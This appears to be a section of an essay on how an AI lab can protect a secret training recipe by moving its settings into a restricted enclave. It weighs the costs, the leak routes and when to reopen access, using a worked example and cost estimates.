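| Everything open internally | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Everything in the enclave | $10 million | $15 million | −$5 million |
| Only the settings in the enclave | $10 million | $4 million | $6 million |

Moving 300 lines of code into the enclave is clearly worthwhile, but moving everything is worse than doing nothing. Moving everything is probably even worse than this comparison suggests, because an enclave with 300 people would be easier to infiltrate than one with 20.

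To make the split, engineers first change the framework to read its settings from a separate file, if it doesn't already. The shared repository keeps a sample file for a small test model, which all 300 engineers can use to check their work. The file with the real settings goes into a repository inside the enclave. To train the real model, someone in the enclave combines those settings with a copy of the framework and starts the run on machines that only the 20 people can log in to.

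The framework can still reveal the secret if the lab isn't careful. An option with a descriptive name could show that the lab uses a new technique, even if the option's value is hidden. The code for that technique should therefore stay in the enclave as a plug-in, a separate component that the framework loads when it starts. Old copies of the settings may also remain in the repository's history, backups and search indexes. It is easier to start the split with a new model than to remove every trace of the current model's settings.

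Error messages are another risk. If a run crashes, the message may include the model's dimensions, and an engineer inside the enclave may want to paste it into a shared channel to get help. She should first try to reproduce the crash with the test model. This will sometimes take hours, and some crashes happen only at full scale. In those cases, the lab has to admit a specialist to the enclave or solve the problem without one.

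The lab must also control code changes that come from outside the enclave. The 280 engineers without access to the settings can still modify the framework that reads them, and one malicious line could send the settings to an external server. People inside the enclave should therefore accept only reviewed versions of the framework, and the enclave's machines should block outgoing connections. Reuters' sources described a similar weakness at OpenAI, where employees often modified internal tools, such as the sandboxes for testing new models, and didn't always test their changes for security problems. OpenAI says it now reviews these tools regularly.

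The split pays for itself only if it hides the method. If the shared framework reveals so much that the chance of theft falls only to 12%, the restriction prevents a loss of $3 million but costs $4 million. That could happen with a new architecture that changes how thousands of chips exchange data, because the method would then be spread across much of the framework. The lab could admit the few engineers who work on that part to the enclave, or it could accept that other employees will know the general idea and protect only the settings.

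### One secret in several places

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues object to matching security controls to types of insight, as the table above does, because one insight often exists in several forms at once and a mapping "would be both incomplete and potentially misleading". A thief who can't copy the code for a training recipe could steal a document about it or get a developer to talk. Their RAND report therefore defines each insight security level as a complete set of protections.

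They are right that classifying code doesn't protect the insight as a whole. If the invented lab only moves its 300 settings into an enclave, the settings may still appear in a planning document, a chat channel, training-run charts and researchers' slides for executives. The finished weights may also reveal some of them.

A lab can avoid this mistake by starting from the insight and listing everywhere it exists. In this case, the planning document, the charts and the discussion of the settings should move into the enclave with the file. The slides can report results without the settings that produced them, and the weights should already have their own protection. The lab can't move what the 20 people remember, so it has to vet them carefully and keep the group small.

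This exercise can change the conclusion. If researchers insist on discussing the settings in a company-wide channel, an enclave for the file won't reduce the chance of theft to 5%. The lab would do better to restrict the channel first. If it won't, team-only access to the file is probably enough, because a stricter rule would add inconvenience without much more protection.

Sorting code by type is still useful for the narrower purpose of setting default access to each repository, because most repositories contain mainly one or two kinds of code. The table gives these defaults, and a list of insights can override them. For example, a serving repository would normally be team-only, but it should move to the enclave if it contains a copy of the secret architecture.

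*Closing the AI Security Gap* similarly proposes that labs keep an inventory of the models they use internally, and suggests they might extend it to training data and proprietary algorithms. An entry for an algorithm would need more detail than one for a model, because no single file defines an algorithm. It could name the insight, its owner, where it exists and who needs it. It should also include a date when the restriction ends unless someone renews it.

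### When to reopen access

A lab should reopen access when a restriction no longer prevents enough loss to cover its cost. Suppose that each month there is a chance h that rivals learn the 300 settings or find something better. The chance that the settings are still worth protecting after t months is

(1 − h)^t

At first the split prevents a loss of $10 million a year and costs $4 million, so it stops being worthwhile when this chance falls below 40%. That takes about 11 months if h is 8% a month, but only about four if h is 20%. A lab in a fast-moving field might therefore need to reopen access within the year, even though it was right to restrict it originally.

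The lab usually won't know when a rival has caught up, because the rival may discover the same method and keep it secret too. The entry therefore needs an expiry date, and the owner should have to give a reason for renewing it. Otherwise the restriction will probably last too long, because an owner may be blamed for a leak but is unlikely to be blamed for the time other people lose to the restriction.

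Some events should trigger a review before that date, such as someone publishing the method, the lab no longer using it, or the release of a product. A release may reveal only part of the secret, as OpenAI's release of o1 did. The lab could then let its employees discuss the general idea freely and keep the recipe in the enclave.

Before loosening access to an old recipe, the lab should compare it with the current one. If the next model uses 280 of the same 300 settings, the old file reveals most of the new recipe. Experiment logs can stay sensitive longer, because a record of what failed at large scale may still save a rival money after the lab has replaced the method that succeeded.

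The lab could widen access in stages, opening the recipe first to all of its pretraining researchers, then to every engineer, and only later considering publication. In the first stage, researchers can use the recipe to improve their own work, and new staff can learn from it. Once every engineer can read it, the lab can also let its ordinary AI agents search the code for flaws. Publication is a separate decision because it helps every competitor, including those that hadn't found the method themselves.

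This schedule suits secrets whose theft would mainly cost the lab money. A dangerous evaluation set or an environment that trains a model to attack computers doesn't become harmless when competitors have something similar, because a criminal who lacks it could still use it. For such material, the lab should ask whether the danger has passed, which may happen long after the commercial advantage is gone.
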